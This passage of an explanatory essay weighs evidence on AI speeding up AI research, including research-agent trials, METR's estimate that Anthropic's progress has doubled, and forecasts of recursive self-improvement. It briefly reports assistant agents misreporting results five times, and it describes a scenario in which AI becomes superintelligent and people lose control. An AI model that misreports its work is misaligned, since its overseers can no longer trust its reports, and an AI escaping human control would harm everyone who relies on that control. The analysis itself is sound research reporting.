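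Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might provide a reward for training better research agents, since it recognised bad work that the agents could not improve. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Twelve models overrated research proposals on SoundnessBench, which is a reason to doubt that models can judge closer cases. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This would be worse than an obviously bad paper, because a laboratory would build its next model on a false result.

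Agents had similar trouble improving their own tools. After some trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, and asked it to fix the harness. It made broad changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an easier problem because it can test every change on benchmark tasks.

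### What two cases can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could answer three-quarters of such questions would still fail at two in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The reasons for the failures are more informative, because they were much the same in both projects and appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did find a dataset with real changes, but it also managed its budget badly, this time by spending all $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test a candidate properly.

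The reviewers may have been harsher than strangers would have been, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Members of the core team also point out that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues could not fairly test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits what the model can do in frontier AI research.

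Twelve co-authors made forecasts before the experiment, which gives some protection against hindsight. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent, so the rejections were no great surprise. The agents' engineering was surprising, because nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and this did not happen.

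Anthropic has tested research judgement one decision at a time. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models read the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

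In these moments, the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in five, Mythos Preview would beat them about 29 per cent of the time overall. It could still help as a second opinion if researchers can tell when to take its advice. The improvement over five months is more encouraging for those who expect research judgement to develop like other abilities, although choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than whether to give up on a project.

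### How long agents can work alone

Most research at a laboratory falls between the scored tasks and the open questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a rescue or a small correction, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, but someone had to be watching closely enough to intervene.

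OpenAI measured its agents' output in tokens and sorted it by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That small share is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that implements it. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence.

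Naam used the charts in OpenAI's report to estimate how long a task its agents can complete reliably without help. He found that they succeeded without intervention only 86 per cent of the time, even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, while METR estimated that Mythos Preview reaches the same rate on three-hour tasks from METR's own set of coding tasks.

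Errors compound here as they do in long mathematical problems. If any failure ended the work, an agent with this success rate would complete a day of 32 such tasks less than 1 per cent of the time. Real agents do better because they catch some of their mistakes. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, assistant agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge noticed every time. In a long project, recovering from errors may matter more than making slightly fewer of them.

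Naam acknowledges that the comparison with METR isn't like for like. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may make a vague request, change her mind halfway or leave out a fact that everyone on the team knows. His reading of the trend is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. He found that July's results were similar to the average for the year so far, while OpenAI says success rates generally rose from January to July. Both could be right if agents got better at finishing tasks with help but not much better at finishing them alone. Researchers may also have given them harder tasks as the models improved.

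Automatic scores seem to overstate how useful agents' work is, though the exact gap is uncertain. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Counting those changes as successes would reward the agent for work that somebody else has to redo.

### Friction against small gains

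Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* argues from weaknesses like these that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each new model brings bigger gains than the last, and that the loop runs without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three assumptions.

Lambert thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's test loss (its average prediction error), but users don't always find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also cites the "complexity brake",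 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's version of the argument that ideas get harder to find.

The August alignment study is some evidence against the first part of this argument, because its agents improved several safety measures together and largely preserved general ability. However, they worked with a short list of scores that people had chosen. The friction is already visible at Anthropic, which says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code, and that employees working with Claude produce far more new ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic has also used Claude to remove some of this friction. In a retrospective test, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Friction therefore doesn't have to keep growing with automation if a laboratory keeps finding and clearing new bottlenecks.

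The opposing claim is that agents don't need the judgement they lack, because many small improvements are enough if each can be measured reliably. The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much such improvements can add up to. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction accuracy, comparable to GPT-2's, on fixed hardware. They cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3. No single invention accounts for this reduction, which is equivalent to forty successive cuts averaging 6.5 per cent.

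People made most of the improvements in the competition, so it is a precedent for small gains more than for automation. Cunningham and Rush also point out that progress in 2024 was mostly catching up with the frontier. They count five contributions attributed to AI, which account for a fairly small share of the total. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek was reassured, for now, by how little the agents had found given the number of tokens used.

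### Whether the gains multiply

Training time is the number of training steps multiplied by the time per step. If one idea cuts the number of steps by 10 per cent and another cuts the time per step by 10 per cent, a run of 100 minutes falls to 81. Because gains like these multiply, a steady supply of them produces exponential improvement. Algorithmic efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year on the GPT-2 measure. To match that pace, a laboratory would need the equivalent of 91 separate cuts of 1 per cent each year. That is fewer than two a week, which doesn't sound impossible for agents that can test thousands of ideas.

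But two ideas may save time by avoiding the same unnecessary calculation. If each saves 10 minutes this way, using both only shortens a 100-minute run to 90 minutes. Some ideas also interfere with each other, which is why Lambert stresses the work of combining them. An agent that tests every idea separately against the original program will overestimate their combined effect. AlphaEvolve and the speedrun avoid this mistake by building on the current best version, so a change counts only if it still helps after the earlier ones.

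The gains from improving any one part of a system are also limited. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, but this cut training time by just 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. More work on the same part can therefore speed up growth only briefly at most, and the search has to move on to other parts.

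Laboratories keep adopting new model designs and chips. The code for these is usually inefficient at first, which gives the agents more to improve. Some of that work only restores speed lost in the change, so a laboratory could record hundreds of real improvements a year without getting faster at the same rate.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If agents were greatly increasing the supply of small gains, public records of discoveries might show it. Cunningham and Rush checked three areas for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026. They relied on agents to collect and analyse the data and warn that mistakes probably remain.

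The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, about eight times the 2025 rate. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, about eleven times the 2025 rate. AI tools or AI security firms account for most of the additional disclosures in both projects. The number of more serious flaws has grown less, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited has grown only slightly.

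In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush think an acceleration is likely but hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but the count doesn't measure how many are worth reading. In 2026, AI also helped resolve three questions from well-known lists of open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Claude helped find a counterexample. Most of these lists are too short to show a change in the pace of progress.

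They found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the area closest to the daily work of making AI training cheaper. Their seven records included the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for image recognition, a chess engine and several purely mathematical problems. An AI system set the latest recognised record in the image contest by cutting the time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but human contestants have made improvements of that size before. The chess engine, Stockfish, has continued to improve at its usual pace. Only one contribution to it is credited to a language model, and that made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Progress on NanoGPT did become more regular after September 2025, and some contestants may have used AI without saying so.

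Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling. In January 2026, another group reported new records on all five optimisation problems it attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on optimisation, that models may be better suited to some areas than others, or that companies keep their best optimisations secret.

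How these records count discoveries may also matter. Every new vulnerability adds to the total, so a thousand agents searching different programs can produce hundreds of separate results. An optimisation record changes only when somebody beats the best existing method, and each new record makes the next one harder to set. Improving a training algorithm is more like setting a record, because a laboratory needs one excellent method and has little use for hundreds of mediocre ones. If so, the surge in security findings is weak evidence of how quickly AI will improve AI. The flat optimisation records are more relevant, but they cover only roughly the first seven months of 2026, and a laboratory that had found a much cheaper way to train its models would have good commercial reasons to keep it out of public contests.

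## How much AI is speeding up AI development

Improvements that a laboratory keeps out of public contests should still show in how fast its models get better. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal records so that METR could measure this speed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

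In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If that is right, the small gains that agents find do add up across a whole laboratory. Outsiders can check only part of this judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

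### How METR measured the pace

The material METR received included benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents, according to METR's list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the most capable models were unreleased, and they finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw these models' scores but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

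The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how it works. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and puts them all on one scale of ability and difficulty. A model can therefore get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. In a simple version of the method,

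expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the questions right. At two units above the difficulty it gets 88 per cent, at four units 98 per cent and at six units 99.8 per cent. Near the maximum score, a large difference in ability produces very few extra right answers, and a few wrongly marked questions can hide the difference. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the scores of its newest models are the least certain.

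To look for an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR's estimates, together with its broader judgements, are:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, using all the evidence | 2 times the old pace | 1.3 to 3 |
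| Slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the old slope | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same slope under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Slope when the analysis includes models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a straight line means exponential growth, and a line twice as steep means faster exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration would keep bending the line upwards even if outside inputs stopped growing.

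### Why training compute does not explain it

Anthropic's training runs were growing both before and after October 2025, so extra compute contributed to progress in both periods. But compute that grows by the same factor every year adds the same number of points every year, so it could make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that training compute used to grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together equal a 12-fold increase in compute. Doubling the yearly gain on the index would then take a 144-fold increase (12 × 12). If algorithms were still improving threefold a year, training compute would have had to grow 48-fold in a year to produce that doubling. A reviewer with the company's compute records would almost certainly notice growth that fast. METR had those records and says it is confident that faster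 growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If compute kept growing fourfold a year, algorithms must have improved 36-fold in a year to account for the rest. That is far above the public estimates. The highest estimate in the earlier table, tenfold a year, would make the line only about 1.5 times as steep. Either Anthropic's methods have improved much faster than outsiders thought, or the index overstates the models' gains.

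Other causes are harder to exclude. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The timing does fit the AI explanation, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. If the pace has doubled and the figure is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before.

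Very little of that help is autonomous. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". One of them described finding promising directions by having Claude try ten ideas at once to see which work, with people still choosing the ideas.

### A steeper line or a single step

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scores partly reflect a larger training run, an objection 80,000 Hours calls the strongest it has seen. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the pace of progress has risen by a factor of only about 1.4.

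On the figures above, the old pace was about 16 index points a year, so 1.9 times that pace is about 30 points and 1.4 times is about 22. The jump would have to account for the other 8 points. A tenfold increase in compute has come with a gain of about 15 points, so a gain of 8 would be expected if Mythos used about three and a half times as much compute as the trend predicted. That is quite possible for a single model, but a laboratory couldn't repeat the jump over the next year without another unusually large training run.

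The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after one jump, its average pace since October 2025 should have fallen as later models arrived. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models. thezvi concludes that a step at Mythos was a reasonable interpretation of the public models but doesn't fit the internal ones. The later models might also have come from unusually large runs, though METR's confidence about compute counts against that. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

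The comparison with other developers also gives 1.4 times, for unrelated reasons. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may understate how good its models were or could have been, which would make its old pace look slower than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. 80,000 Hours describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up. A company catching up can speed up by adopting methods others have already found, but only until it reaches the frontier. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced it was real.

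### The chips that run experiments

Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted the acceleration but disputed its cause. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but laboratories also use chips to test ideas, and they have a strong incentive to buy more chips when AI makes each researcher more productive. Tadepalli calculated that accounting for the compute used to test ideas brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

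He illustrates the argument with an equation for the speed of software progress:

speed = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The equation comes from Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If AI doubles effective labour and the number of chips stays the same, software progress speeds up by 46 per cent. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

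In explaining the past year, it is reasonable to credit AI for the extra chips too, on the grounds that Anthropic would not have bought so many if AI hadn't made them more useful. But the chips depend on factories and investors, so they count as an outside input in judging whether the loop would sustain itself. Tadepalli's argument is thus a more precise form of the complaint about compute spending that Dean Ball reported.

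Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation, but the equation's form matters for longer forecasts. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's opposing estimates, and so leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips sets a ceiling on progress.

### How much faster the staff work

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the company's speed. Redwood Research had raised similar questions about the earlier survey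 that found a fourfold gain, including what exactly Anthropic had asked and how long people spent answering.

Estimates of the gain from AI depend on what workers are asked. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take has tripled her speed, but the value of her work hasn't changed if nobody needed the other two.

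Output of code is easier to count. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) worked out what such a figure might mean for researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, one standard formula gives

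gain = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of time that was spent coding. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. New code may also be wordier. If it takes twice as many lines as old code to do the same job, the eightfold increase in lines is really fourfold, and the gain is only twofold.

A gain in labour becomes a smaller gain in the pace of the whole laboratory. Greenblatt's exponent reduces it once, because researchers share the work with chips. It shrinks again because, with efficiency growing threefold and training compute fourfold, algorithms supply only about 44 per cent of progress. If growth in both kinds of compute stays as it was, the reports imply:

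| Report | Gain in research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of improvement in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers, lower figure | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Lines of code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Staff poll, Mythos 5 | 6 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Staff poll, best internal model | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

So the 12-fold figure isn't absurd, and if accurate, it would be enough to explain METR's central estimate. The code figures explain only the bottom of METR's range. Anyone who distrusts the polls, as METR does, has to explain much of the acceleration by other means, such as extra research compute or evidence that Anthropic redacted.

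Anthropic has also published a measure of how much research Claude "leads". By the company's count, that share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and 80,000 Hours points out that people still supervised the work. The rise shows a very quick change in who does the work, but the share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude had done that 26 per cent instantly and nothing else had changed, the research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

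### Redactions and Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could not describe some of what it saw, including key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that this undisclosed evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to fit it together.

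Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about a roadmap makes sense only if Anthropic has found something worth copying, which fits a real acceleration. A company preparing to sell shares could also benefit from giving that impression.

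Bot Mutiny also lists some weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

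The estimates have a practical use because Anthropic has set a threshold for self-improvement, which it would reach when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic says that by then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. METR's staff have twice reviewed the company's case that it is below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

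In its August report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold. METR also said that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, since METR's interval for the slope runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waits until such an estimate is clearly above 2 may have passed the threshold months earlier.

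Anthropic has since changed its position. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in the latest filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications.

### What a doubled pace implies for the loop

A doubled pace is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, but METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If outside inputs grow steadily and the pace has settled, then

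loop strength = AI's share of the acceleration × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

With a speed-up of 2 and a share of 80 per cent, this is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The loop sustains itself only at 1 or above. Other combinations give:

| Speed-up | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

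METR's central estimates fall between Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 and the roughly 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Naam could still be right if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

But this formula always gives an answer below 1, whatever the data, because it assumes that the pace has settled, which never happens in a self-sustaining loop. A loop heading for an explosion would also pass through a doubled pace, and at that point it would look the same as a loop about to level off. The difference would show in the pace afterwards. If inputs keep growing as before and the loop's strength stays at 0.4, Anthropic's models will keep improving at about twice the old rate. A loop above the threshold would soon raise that to three and then four times. According to 80,000 Hours, METR saw some signs that the speed-up is still increasing, but a year of data can't show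 much about a change within that year.

The staff polls allow a rough update of the other test, in which each extra index point had to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. At 30 points a year, the index rises about 10 points in four months, so a doubling in that time works out to 7 per cent a point, well short of the threshold. If only two months separated the models, it would be almost 15 per cent a point. The threshold may also have changed, since it depends on how fast research effort is growing, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's has probably grown quickly. The poll can't settle whether the threshold has been met, because even its own readers call it very weak.

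METR also looked for bottlenecks. It found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, though it changed its view several times as it learned more and isn't confident. This is direct evidence against the sceptics' first and fourth premises, at least for a year and for work of this kind. It is weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating, because a shortage can slow a laboratory long before stopping its progress.

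The evidence is also a weak guide to broad capabilities. The index consists mostly of tasks that a program can mark, where training with verifiable rewards works best, and METR's list of bottlenecks leaves out the slow feedback from patients, customers and factories. The index could also understate progress. METR points out that the rate of improvement in AI's mathematics scores has hardly increased, even though AI systems have begun to settle famous open problems. Because scores can overstate or understate usefulness, the doubling is best taken to describe well-specified work.

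### What forecasters made of it

Several people who study AI risk changed their forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. thezvi made only minor changes, having already expected something like this, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

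These forecasts don't all need the pace to keep rising. If it stayed at twice the old rate, the next two years would bring as much progress as four years did at the old rate. 80,000 Hours illustrates the scale with Claude, which in late 2023 was a chatbot that could not look at a photo. Two years later, Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. Two more steps of that size might be enough for superintelligence, or might only produce an extremely good programmer. The outcome depends on whether progress at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and therefore on the first two premises.

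Other forecasts do depend on the pace rising. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI research doesn't reach the speed-up METR measured until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have lost any real chance of controlling their future. 80,000 Hours describes how this might happen, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. For the periods to keep halving, the loop's strength would have to be well above the threshold. Reaching an early milestone ahead of schedule is only weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, since a loop with strength 0.4 would have reached it too.

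The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. As thezvi quotes him, Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend on the curve used. A straight line from 1 per cent in February 2026 through 26 per cent in August reaches 100 per cent around February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is often how new technologies spread, passes 90 per cent a year earlier. Both curves assume that the last part of the work is like the first. Agents failed on open-ended questions in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which is a reason to expect the last part to take longer. OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

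Patel's November 2026 forecast that systems will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months depends on the third premise. It doesn't imply a similar date for other jobs, where retraining and notes substitute less well for continual learning. Ball expects rapid progress from weak recursion alone, so his forecast doesn't require AI to choose its own goals.

The slower forecasts, such as Lambert's and Naam's, rest mainly on the fourth premise. The new evidence weakens the sceptics' case most on this premise, because METR looked for strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and did not see them. The sceptics can reply that rapid growth in research compute would hide diminishing returns for as long as that growth continues. Anthropic could test that reply by publishing how fast its research compute has grown since October 2025.
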